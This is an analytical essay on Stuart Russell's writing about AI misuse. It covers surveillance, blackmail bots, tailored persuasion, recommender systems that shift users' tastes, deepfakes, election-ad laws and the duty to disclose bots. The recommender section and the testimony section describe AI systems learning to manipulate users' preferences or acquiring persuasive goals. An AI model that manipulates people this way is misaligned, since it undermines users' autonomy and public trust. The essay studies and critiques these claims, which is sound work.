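# Stuart Russell on the Misuse of AI: Surveillance, Manipulation, Deepfakes and the Disclosure of Bots

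## Surveillance and the control of behaviour

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He is best known for arguing that the usual way of building AI, which he calls the standard model, is dangerous because it gives a machine a fixed objective to pursue. People are bad at writing down what they want, and a machine more capable than they are will achieve the objective they wrote even if it differs from what they want. His alternative, provably beneficial AI, is a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off.

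That theory concerns harm nobody intends. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also has a chapter on misuse, meaning the use of AI by people who intend harm or control, and he returned to parts of the subject in 2023 in the *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* for a US Senate subcommittee. He distinguishes misuse from loss of control and, in chapter 10 (pages 253 to 256), from overuse, in which people hand so much of their civilisation to machines that they stop learning how to run it. These problems need different remedies. Better-designed machines would help with loss of control, and Russell thinks overuse needs a change of culture, but neither remedy would do much to stop secret police whose machines already do what they want.

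### Watching everyone

Russell begins chapter 4 (pages 103 and 104) with the Stasi, the secret police of East Germany. The Stasi kept files on most households, monitored phone calls, read letters and hid cameras in flats and hotels. It preferred to break dissidents psychologically rather than jail them. All this took enormous labour. Russell repeats an estimate that more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants, and another that the paper files ran to twenty billion pages, more than any human organisation could process and act on. (A quarter is a very high figure, and his endnote on the workforce points to Wikipedia. The argument would survive a much lower one.)

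AI removes the limit that human labour places on surveillance. In an endnote to *Human Compatible*, Russell estimates that a single specialised Google processor of the time could read about a million pages a second. At that rate, reading the whole Stasi archive would take five and a half hours. He writes that intelligence agencies have used speech recognition and keyword spotting for years, and that newer systems increasingly follow the content of what people say and do, in text, speech or video. Where a regime adopts these systems for control, it will be as if each citizen had a personal Stasi operative on duty day and night.

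Russell's argument extends to free countries because companies there collect and sell records of purchases, browsing, calls and texts, electrical appliance use, employment and health. Phones and connected cars reveal location, and street cameras recognise faces. Each record is of little interest alone, but Russell worries that software can combine them into a fairly complete picture of how a person lives, whom they like and how they will vote. By comparison, he says, the Stasi "will look like amateurs".

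This is hard to dispute as a claim about the volume of information, but as a claim about control it overlooks the Stasi's power to ruin someone's career or arrest their brother, which a data broker does not have. Surveillance systems also make errors. In an invented country of 50 million people with 5,000 active dissidents, a system that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly would flag about 4,950 dissidents along with roughly 500,000 people who have done nothing. A police force that needs evidence would find such a list nearly useless. One that only wants everybody to feel watched might be content with it, which is why the same technology is so much more alarming in some states than in others.

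In his 2023 testimony, Russell sorts the well-studied risks of current systems under bias, manipulation, disinformation and employment, with no separate heading for surveillance. From the book, he mostly carried forward the account of how whoever holds the information gathered by surveillance uses it to change what people do.

### Automated blackmail

The crudest method Russell describes (pages 104 and 105) is automated blackmail. A system that reads, listens or watches detects something its target should not be doing, contacts the target, and extracts as much money as it can. Russell thinks such systems would improve fast through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher numerical reward. The hard part is often finding a number that captures what the designer wants, but here that number is simply the money collected. The software could vary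 the opening message, the size of the demand and the deadline, record what each victim paid, and shift towards whatever brought in the most, without a person having to grade the results.

Russell says that when he suggested this to a computer security expert in early 2015, the expert laughed and told him it was already happening. His published example is Delilah, which he says became the first widely known blackmail bot in July 2016.

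Delilah was real, but it is a poor example of AI misuse. Russell's source is Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. In *Have you met Delilah?*, Litan (2016) described malware that people picked up from adult and gaming sites. It gathered details of the victim's family and workplace and could film them through their own webcam. Its operators mainly targeted insiders, and The Register (2016) called it probably the first malware written to extort people into stealing data from their employers. Litan mentions no learning of any kind, and reported that Delilah still needed "a high level of human involvement" to work out who was worth extorting. Criminals who lacked the necessary skills could hire specialists in manipulation. The program also had bugs that froze victims' screens for ten seconds at a time. Both accounts trace back to one Israeli intelligence firm, Diskin Advanced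 Technologies.

Delilah automated the spying and left the blackmail to people. The learning loop Russell describes is a separate step, and it faces obstacles he does not discuss. Reinforcement learning usually needs a great many attempts, and each failed attempt at blackmail creates a witness with a motive to call the police. Payment, the reward the system would learn from, arrives late or never, and when the aim is espionage or political obedience, there is no simple numerical reward. However, current language models can easily hold a convincing correspondence with a frightened stranger, which software could not do in 2016. A blackmailer could therefore now automate most of the work without reinforcement learning.

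### Messages made for one reader

A subtler way to change behaviour is to change what people believe. Advertisers and propagandists have always done this, but Russell (page 105) says AI adds two things. Software can track a person's reading habits, preferences and likely state of knowledge, and write a message that has the most effect on that person with the least risk of disbelief. It can also record whether the person opened the message, how long they spent on it and which links they followed, and use this as immediate feedback for the next attempt.

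The weak point in Russell's argument is its reliance on reading time and clicks as feedback, because these measure attention, which is only a loose guide to persuasion. Someone may read a message to the end because it enrages them, then follow the link to find out who wrote it. A system trained on these signals will get very good at getting people to read its messages, but it may not get good at changing their minds. Testing this would mean sending people tailored and untailored versions of the same case and then asking them what they think. Russell offers no such comparison in *Human Compatible*. His mechanism is plausible, but he leaves open the size of the effect, which matters most in deciding how worried to be.

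By 2023 Russell had extended the concern to language models. He told the senators that because these models learn by imitating human writing, much of which aims to persuade, they may pick up persuasive goals. A model might argue to one user that global warming is a serious threat and to another that it is a hoax, depending on how each conversation began. He warned that with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, even a slight, accidental bias could move public opinion, for instance towards hostility to China. He presented this as a possibility and gave no measurements. The example also goes beyond misuse, since nobody in it intends to influence opinion.

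### Scoring citizens

Governments can control behaviour more directly by measuring it and attaching rewards and punishments to it. Russell describes this (page 106) as the state treating people as reinforcement learning algorithms and training them to optimise an objective it has chosen. He names no country and presents the scheme as a temptation, especially for officials who think like engineers. In his account, they reason that things would go better if everyone behaved well and contributed to progress, that technology can now measure behaviour and contributions, and that everyone would therefore gain from a system of monitoring, reward and punishment.

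One of Russell's objections is the psychological harm of living this way. His example is a visit to a sick friend in hospital, which he writes has no more moral significance under such a system than stopping at a red light. Suppose the patient has ten friends, of whom three care enough to give up an afternoon (the numbers are invented). Those three visit, and the patient knows they came out of affection. If the state then awards points for visiting the sick and nine friends come, the patient can't tell the original three from the other six, and any given visitor is twice as likely to have come for the points as out of affection. The friends who would have come anyway also lose, because they can no longer show their affection by visiting.

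He then brings in Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, people optimise the measure and it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. In his example, *US News & World Report* used faculty salaries in its college rankings, since pay may once have gone along with faculty quality. Universities then raised salaries at students' expense, and the connection between pay and quality weakened. Similarly, a hospital visitor might stay for exactly as long as the system requires. Russell points out that the scheme's designers have made the mistake of the standard model, confusing the objective they wrote down with the one they had.

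His remaining objection (page 107) is that a single measure of virtue does not capture how differently people contribute. A man who never visits anybody but mends half the street's roofs would score badly. A government could also measure roof repairs, and then everything else people do for one another, but each addition would require more monitoring and so add to the psychic cost.

These arguments are good ones against a well-meaning planner but much weaker against a tyrant. A state that wants kindness gets only an imitation of it, but a state that wants outward obedience gets what it measures, so Goodhart's law is little problem for it. Not every reward makes an act meaningless, either. People already earn tax relief for donations and good reputations for generosity, and charity has survived both. The damage Russell describes seems to depend on how much of life the score covers and how serious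 its consequences are.

### Recommender systems and the predictable user

Russell thinks a training scheme of this sort already runs on billions of people, though no government ordered it. A recommender system is the software that chooses which posts, videos or articles each user of a platform sees, and platforms typically build it to maximise clicks or another sign of engagement. In chapter 1 of *Human Compatible* (pages 8 and 9), Russell argues that changing people until they are easier to predict serves this goal better than learning what they like.

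An invented example shows how this could increase clicks. A platform shows someone 100 items that suit their present tastes, and they click on half of them, for a total of 50 clicks. Suppose instead that the first 20 items are ones they like less and click on only 30 per cent of the time, but that these items gradually shift their tastes, so that they click on 90 per cent of the remaining 80. The total is then 6 plus 72, or 78, because the system loses four clicks early on and gains 32 later. This could happen without anyone programming the system to manipulate people, as long as it counts later clicks as well as the next one.

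Russell puts that important condition in an endnote. A simple algorithm trained to predict the next click may not have this effect, because its training does not reward giving up the four clicks. Russell writes that reinforcement learning systems will have the effect if they keep some representation of the user's state or history. A simple algorithm may also have it when a company uses A/B testing, which means trying two versions on different groups of users and keeping the more profitable one, because the company may then select for manipulation without knowing it.

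Russell also argues that people with extreme views are more predictable in what they click on, so the system pushes users towards extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences. These are very large effects to attribute to an algorithm, even with his caveat that some humans helped. The premise is also doubtful. A devoted gardener is as predictable as a fascist, so selecting for predictability would not obviously push users towards extreme politics.

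In his 2023 testimony, Russell based the claim on "theoretical analysis and simulations", and appealed to common sense for the link to extremism. He cited a paper he co-wrote, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which tests different recommenders on simulated users. Each user has tastes *u*, and the engagement from an item *x* is the product *u·x*. The user picks from the items on offer with a probability proportional to e^(β*u·x*), adjusted for how common each kind of item is. The number β sets how consistently users choose what they like best, from almost at random when β is low to nearly always when it is high. After each choice, their tastes drift towards whatever they expect the system to keep serving.

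The team compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They also trained a version with a penalty. It earned credit for engagement, and equal credit for serving items that users would have liked with their original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed on a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items judged by original tastes | Same items judged by random-feed tastes |
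|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by shifting users' tastes into one narrow range. Users ended up readily clicking on things they would originally have considered almost worthless. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty removed most of the problem but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss large enough for a platform to notice.

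Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They made β higher in certain regions of taste, so that users there were more predictable and more profitable. They add that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The simulation therefore shows that a recommender will find and use such an opportunity if one exists. Russell told the senators that the evidence suggests real recommenders do learn to manipulate their users, which is a stronger claim than his own paper supports.

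### What happens on real feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the top ten tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets without knowing which was which. The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship and more hostility to political opponents (0.24 each), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Users also liked the political tweets picked by the algorithm less than those from the chronological feed.

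Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's own research centre, funded this study by Milli and colleagues. It supports him on one point, that engagement is a poor measure of what people want, as his criticism of the standard model would predict. But the results of the obvious fix, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see, are awkward for him. The feed became less angry and less partisan, but partisanship fell mainly because users saw fewer tweets from the other side. The feed remained about as hostile towards users' opponents as before. A machine that faithfully served those stated preferences might make feeds less partisan largely by letting people hear less from those they disagree with.

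The audit was a snapshot, so it could not show whether a feed changes anyone over time. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues came closer to showing this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). During the 2024 US election season, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved such posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week, while control groups saw their normal feeds.

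People's feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and cooled by 2.48 degrees when they saw more. The team compares each shift to about three years of the long-run change in American attitudes, but each could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four degrees, and the effects on anger and sadness were not detected after the experiment ended. Longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, which replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, found no effect on polarisation. Milli and colleagues note that those trials could not capture a slower process in which the algorithm changes what people write.

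One result from X is evidence against Russell's mechanism. Adding or removing hostile posts made no measurable difference to engagement, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Political posts in general drew more engagement than other posts, so an engagement-maximising system may still show users many hostile posts along with other political content. But if making people angrier at their opponents does not bring more clicks, the platform lacks the incentive central to Russell's argument, at least over a week.

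None of these studies measured whether users became more predictable, which is what Russell claims. A proper test would follow people for months on a recommender that optimises long-run engagement, compare them with a group on a random or chronological feed, and check whose clicks became easier to predict. In the testimony Russell blamed the lack of large experiments on the platforms' secrecy and bad faith. His phrase "cannot be carried out" was too strong, given the Facebook and Instagram trials and how much researchers can do with a browser extension. Extensions still have limits. Piccardi and colleagues had to take their extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds because they could not see all the posts available to X, and an extension can reorder what a platform sends but cannot change the algorithm that learns from the user. Russell asked Congress to make companies open their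 systems and data to researchers wherever these reach large numbers of citizens and could manipulate them, and he wanted the same access to chatbots. He also expects eventual rules against designs that consistently manipulate preferences (page 252 of *Human Compatible*). A regulator could hardly enforce such a rule without this access, because it could not tell which designs broke it.

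## Deepfakes, disinformation and the right to mental security

Forged evidence can also change what people believe. A deepfake is realistic synthetic video, image or audio of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. In *Human Compatible* (pages 105 and 106), Russell predicted that more or less anyone in the world would be able to make one from little more than a verbal description. His example was phone footage of a senator accepting a bribe from a cocaine dealer.

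Russell was right about the technology. By 2025, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could turn a typed description into a short video with matching speech. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the imitations that campaigns now use as almost indistinguishable from real people's voices and likenesses. Minor candidates use them too. OPB (2026) reported that the heaviest user in Oregon this year was Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide who lost his primary for a seat in Congress. An ad in a Texas Senate race came fairly close to Russell's example. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the ad, in which Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

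Russell also expected bots with millions of false identities to post so much that they would swamp people trying to exchange truthful information. In 2023 he told the Senate that more than 300 fully automated "news" websites already existed and that most of their articles were fake or empty.

### Whether people believe the fakes

Russell wrote that deepfakes can induce "unshakeable beliefs in things that never happened". His endnote cites a television show rather than a study. In *Derren Brown: Apocalypse* (2012), a British illusionist convinces one unsuspecting person that meteors are destroying the world. Russell offers the show as a low-tech example of the same weakness, but it is poor evidence. The show surrounded its target with staged events, while most people see a deepfake as one clip among many and can look for other reports of the event. The show also involved only one target, so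 we cannot infer from it how many others would have been fooled.

Expert witnesses argued over the question in a lawsuit about Hawaii's election deepfake law. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints much of the ruling. The state's expert called deepfakes realistic and "sticky", and said they can spread too fast for a correction to catch up. The challengers' expert replied that written misinformation is also convincing, sticky and fast, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced the spread of false claims. The state's expert agreed that people with better media literacy are less likely to believe political deepfakes. This suggests that many people can resist forming the false belief in the first place, but it doesn't refute Russell, because a belief that training could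 have prevented may still be hard to remove once somebody holds it.

Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, told Rogelberg that voters may recognise an ad as AI-made and still be influenced by the misinformation in it. Presumably few Texans thought Talarico really takes a crayon to his Bible, but the ad could still have left them with an impression of him, as a cartoon would.

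Ridout also worries that some voters will give up and believe nothing. This would help anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording. A politician who calls a real tape a forgery sounds desperate to a voter who thinks one recording in a hundred is fake, but reasonable to one who thinks a third are. Ridout offers this as a warning, without experimental evidence, but the reasoning is sound. Russell worries about people believing false things, but his chapter overlooks that widespread fakery may do as much harm by stopping them from believing true ones.

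### The right to mental security

Russell suggests that everyone should have a right to mental security, meaning the right to live in a largely true information environment (page 107). He compares it to the right to security of person, which Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises, and to most people's ability to go about their day without constant fear of injury. He thinks people need a right to mental security because they tend to believe their eyes and ears, and trust friends, teachers and some news outlets to be sincere. Nobody expects politicians or used-car salespeople to be truthful, but he says people still have trouble believing how brazenly they sometimes lie.

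The Universal Declaration contains no right to mental security. Articles 18 and 19 protect freedom of thought and opinion, which depend partly on the information that reaches a person. But Article 19 also protects the freedom to impart information and ideas through any media, with no exception for false ones. Russell concludes that anyone, anywhere, has the right to tell other people untrue things. He accepts that democracies have good reasons to fear government control of speech, but he complains that they never pursued the idea that freedom of thought requires access to true information, and instead placed "a naïve trust" in the truth winning out.

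This trust is partly justified, because evidence of what really happened keeps emerging and a lie has to withstand all of it. But that takes time, and a fake that appears on the Sunday before a Tuesday vote only has to be believed for two days.

The right itself is harder to defend, because violations are hard to pin on anyone. A person who is punched knows who violated his physical security, but a largely true information environment depends on what millions of people say, and no one of them destroys it by being wrong. Probably only a government could try to guarantee such an environment, and Russell doesn't want a government deciding what is true. Mental security therefore makes more sense as a policy goal than as a right enforceable in court.

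### Sources that vouch for each other

Russell says (page 108) that, for now, people rely on fact-checking websites and on platforms that flag false content or direct users to verified sources. He thinks all of these efforts share the weakness that people trust a source because other trusted sources vouch for it.

Suppose five honest newspapers vouch for one another, and fifty fake ones do the same. A program that scores each paper by how many well-scored papers endorse it will find two internally consistent groups. The endorsements don't show which group is honest, and if the number of endorsements counts, the fake papers will score higher. Russell thought in 2019 that reputation systems already appeared to be failing for major outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

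His first remedy is to add sources that are as close as possible to ground truth. Notaries are such a source for legal documents and property. They usually have no stake in the transaction, and governments or professional bodies license them. Russell would like formal standards, qualifications and licences for fact-checkers too. He argues that a single fact that is certainly true can discredit any number of sources that contradict it.

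Much depends on the word "certainly" here. If ten independent sources, each right 70 per cent of the time, all report the same thing, then with no other information the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. A notary who never errs would overrule them, but one who errs once in a thousand cases would not, because the notary's evidence counts only 999 to 1 against them. The odds would still favour the ten sources by nearly 5 to 1. If all ten had copied the story from one place, though, they would count as a single source, with odds of 2.3 to 1, and the notary's evidence would easily outweigh theirs. Fake news sites copy each other constantly, so finding out who copied whom may be as useful as having a notary.

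The other difficulty is that notaries deal with narrow facts, such as who signed a deed. A fact-checker could similarly establish that a senator was in another city on the day of the supposed bribe. But much political misinformation is about broader questions, such as whether the senator's tax policy hurt the poor.

Russell's second remedy is to make lying expensive (page 109). Some hotel sites accept reviews only from people who have booked and paid for a room through the site, and he reports that their ratings are far less biased than those on sites open to everyone. However, a hotel that books its own room to praise itself gets most of the money back, while a rival who wants to leave a bad review pays full price. A charge like this would hurt bot armies, which depend on posting being nearly free, but it would do little to stop a political campaign, which already expects to pay each time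 its ads are shown.

He also has hopes for codes of conduct (page 110). Almost nobody knowingly wants to hear lies, and no news outlet wants a reputation for telling them, so he expects reputable outlets to adopt codes that favour truth-telling and to accept outside fact-checking. Platforms could then let users see only those outlets. This would probably help people who already want accurate news. But plenty of people enjoy, and rarely question, stories that make their opponents look bad, and they would have little reason to switch the filter on.

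### Watermarks, provenance and a big red frame

In his 2023 testimony, Russell put more weight on technical measures. He asked for enforceable standards on labelling and on provenance, a verifiable record of where content came from and whether a machine made or altered it. He also wanted watermarks on both original and machine-made content, and tools to detect unlabelled machine-made content.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Russell complained that dozens of coalitions were each writing their own labelling standards, and said governments needed to unify them. When Senator Amy Klobuchar objected that a small notice at the end of a fake video would not help much, he suggested a big red frame around every machine-generated image. He compared this to the rules that forced credit card companies to print in large type the interest rates and fees they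 had once hidden in 14 pages of tiny print.

Short pieces of text are harder to label. For these, Russell backed an idea from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. AI companies would keep an encrypted copy of everything their models write, and a platform could then check an uploaded text against these copies without seeing anyone's private conversations.

All of these marks can be lost. A provenance record attached to a file disappears if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark hidden in the image is harder to remove, but cropping, compressing or redrawing the image with another AI model can weaken or erase it. A forger can also reword a text until it no longer matches the stored copy. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who testified beside Russell, pointed out that anyone can download open models and retrain them cheaply, and that not everyone who does so will obey a labelling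 law. C2PA, a provenance standard that AI companies and platforms have been joining, has similar limits, and The Decoder's *AI researchers open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy* called it far from a solution.

Partial labelling may even help the most malicious forgers. If 100 of 1,000 clips are fake and 80 of those fakes are labelled, only 20 of the 920 unlabelled clips are fake. A viewer who knows this should lower their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled clip is fake from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. The 20 fakes that benefit will mostly come from people who removed the label on purpose.

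Marking genuine recordings avoids part of this problem, because honest people have a reason to cooperate. A news agency whose cameras sign each file can prove where its footage came from, whatever forgers do. But a missing signature proves little until most cameras sign their files, and viewers would learn to distrust bystanders' phone videos first.

### Bans and the courts

Russell's remaining remedy is to penalise people who create fictitious recordings of real people. In 2019 he argued (page 109) that this should at least be possible, since many countries and US states forbid recording a phone call without permission. In 2023 he went further and said regulations should prevent the depiction of real people in fictitious events, except in good-faith satire.

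He also signed *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, an open letter of February 2024, according to The Decoder and VKTR's *More than 300 international experts release open letter*. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the letter called for criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates or helps spread harmful deepfakes, and for a requirement that AI companies stop their products from making them. The letter's limit to *harmful* deepfakes improves on Russell's own wording, which would ban most historical dramas, such as films about presidents, because they invent scenes and usually aren't satire.

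More than 30 US states now have laws that cover AI in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Most require a label. Some states, such as Texas and Maryland, ban realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters, and others, including Montana and Virginia, let the person depicted sue. No federal law covers such ads.

Judges have rejected several of the state laws. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI content about elections. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez blocked it because counter-speech, meaning replies and corrections, would restrict speech less. He then struck it down in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that the law exempted satire only if it carried a label, and that Mendez found the law both censored and compelled speech. Mendez also struck down a separate California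 law that gave platforms 72 hours to remove election deepfakes after a complaint. Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025) noted that he found it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

The Hawaii ruling of January 2026 is more damaging to Russell's position, because Hawaii's law was close to the big red frame he had asked for. It allowed realistic fakes in election ads only with a disclaimer, which had to stay on screen for the whole video in letters at least as large as any others. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Judge Shanlyn Park's objection that the law punished a risk of harm to a candidate, whereas defamation and fraud typically require actual harm. She also found that the state had not shown why counter-speech, voter education and existing laws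 would fail.

In effect, the court wrote into law the trust that Russell calls naive. But it did not find that counter-speech works better than a ban. The experts disagreed on whether it does, and American law requires the government to show that milder measures would not be enough. Russell's 2023 proposal would probably fare worse than Hawaii's law, since it covers all fictitious depictions at all times of year. A narrower version has better prospects. The challengers themselves suggested letting only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue, which would bring the law closer to ordinary defamation law.

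The European Union's AI Act is more lenient toward satire. It requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but if the work is evidently satirical or artistic, they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it.

Minnesota has kept two tougher laws, though courts have not yet made a final ruling on whether they violate free speech. One bans deepfakes meant to influence elections, even if they are labelled. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that an appeals court refused to suspend this law because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask. The other law bans AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. It passed in May 2026 by 197 votes to 1. Elon Musk's company xAI waited until five days before the law took effect to sue. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's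 Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge took that delay as a strong sign that the company faced no irreparable harm.

The nudification ban targets the company that supplies the tool, as proposed in the 2024 letter. Speakers on MPR News (2026) suggested that the ban will be easier to defend than California's election law because it does not restrict political speech. Congress has also found intimate images easier to regulate than political speech. Its Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, but does not cover campaign ads.

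### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms therefore tested voluntary disclosure and a patchwork of state laws. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and about 90 per cent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

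The Wesleyan Media Project tracked disclosure during the campaign. Its May counts come from *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, its September counts from *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and its October counts from Rogelberg.

| Count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
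| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% |

Campaigns may have grown less honest as the election approached, but some of the change may only reflect the researchers getting better at spotting AI ads without disclaimers. One way they found AI ads was by searching for disclaimers, which was bound to find the honest ones first. They also say they undercount AI ads, since many uses of AI leave no visible trace. The ads they missed are unlikely to have carried a disclaimer, so the true share without one is probably higher than 70 per cent.

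The $187 million total includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so it is not the amount spent on deepfakes. An ad without a label did not necessarily break a law, because many state laws cover only fakes of real candidates and, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, many apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of laws for the missing labels.

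Where a law does apply, enforcement is slow. Oregon's disclosure law was two years old when the state began investigating Lockwood's videos, and OPB called him a test case. The investigation was still going on in July, after his May primary. If the videos had won him the nomination, a fine would have been a small penalty by comparison.

### Who would rate the sources

Bans and labels both need someone to judge individual pieces of content. In his testimony, Russell said he would rather have independent bodies rate sources of information, with platforms letting users filter by those ratings, than have platforms moderate content themselves. His models are industries that cannot work without honest information. Stock markets would collapse if companies could make up their quarterly figures, so they have auditors. Property markets have title registries and notaries.

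Russell wants governments to help with licences and standards for these bodies, which raises an obvious worry about capture, because a government that can license a fact-checker can also take the licence away. Judge Park raised a similar concern about Hawaii's law, which she thought left room for officials to enforce it according to their own biases. Russell anticipated the objection in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that no one wants a Ministry of Truth. He also told the senators that he was "absolutely not" proposing one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record. He compared his idea to the courts, which have standards for finding out the truth but "don't say what the truth is".

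That isn't quite right, because courts do decide what is true whenever they reach a verdict. He presumably means that legislators set the procedure and leave the verdict to others. But courts resist capture because they have judges with secure tenure, public hearings, appeals and a lawyer on each side, and a licensed fact-checker would have none of these unless the law provided them. Auditors have a different advantage, because a false figure eventually fails to match a bank balance, while many political claims never face such a clear test.

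Private raters with no licence would avoid the danger from government, but they would bring back the circularity Russell wanted to remove. He noticed that bogus fact-checking sites were springing up to declare "truth as lies and lies as truth". Letting users choose among raters would make it harder to capture all of them, though many people would choose one that favours their side. Raters might do better to judge how an outlet behaves, such as whether it names its owners, corrects its mistakes and keeps the original files of its recordings. Anyone can check those things, so a biased rater would be easier to catch.

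## The right to know whether one is talking to a machine

Ratings and labels help people judge public material, but much deception happens in private messages that only one person reads. Russell's remedy is a disclosure duty, a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Much of this duty is now law, unlike the right to mental security he proposes.

### How the proposal grew

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave the subject one sentence. He cited a new Californian law forbidding AI systems to impersonate humans in certain circumstances as one of a few signs of progress in governing AI (p. 251). Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, had already proposed in 2016 that machines identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote in 2019 that people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system.

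Russell pressed the point harder after the EU proposed its own rule. The Guardian reported in October 2021 that he wanted countries around the world to adopt it. A year later, in PoliticsHome's *Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences*, he called the right to know "entirely necessary". In his 2023 testimony, he asked the Senate to support an "absolute right to know if one is interacting with a person or a machine".

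Russell told the senators that he had given the European law's early drafting team extensive analysis, advised members of the European Parliament and spoken in committees. He didn't say which articles he worked on, so crediting him with the disclosure rule would be a guess. He also overstated the rule when he wrote in PoliticsHome that it "bans the impersonation of human beings by AI". It only requires companies to inform people that they are dealing with an AI, so a chatbot can have a human name and an invented childhood as long as its users know it is a chatbot.

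The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell leads, had made the right to know a policy priority by January 2026, according to *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of one of the association's webinars. The association also wanted companies to prove before release that their systems would not cross certain lines, such as impersonating humans or advising on bioweapons. In the summary's paraphrase, Russell thought that one impersonation a month might be acceptable, while the limit for the risk of human extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million per year.

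A paraphrase is weak evidence of what he thinks, but the remark need not contradict an absolute right. People have a right to a fair trial even though courts sometimes fail to give them one. It is harder to tell whether the monthly allowance would apply to a whole company or to each user. For a company with 100 million users, one lapse a month would be an excellent record, but one per user would mean 100 million deceptions a month.

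People also use the phrase "right to know" to mean a right to know when AI systems shape decisions about them. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with the association, reports that its director chairs a working group on this right. The duty to disclose bots doesn't cover such cases. If a human bank clerk turns down a loan based on the output of the bank's software, the applicant has been talking to a person, so the duty doesn't entitle him to be told about the software, although he might care far more about that than about who delivered the news.

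### Why Russell wants it

Some of the harm bots do comes from their numbers. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (page 106) that marketplaces such as eBay, Taobao and Amazon are constantly at war with bot armies, because buyers rely on reviews to decide whom to trust. If a seller has 40 honest reviews averaging three stars, 60 fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.2. A duty to disclose bots adds little here, because nobody would pay for a fake review that admits a machine wrote it. The US Federal Trade Commission has banned fake reviews since 2024, whoever writes them, but the people responsible are hard to catch.

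Fraud against individuals is a better argument for the duty to disclose bots. In early 2023, in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Russell warned about phishing, in which criminals pose as someone trustworthy to get passwords or money. He said people would find it very hard to tell whether a real person was writing if a chatbot started a conversation tailored to them. He was already seeing fake people with complete résumés on LinkedIn.

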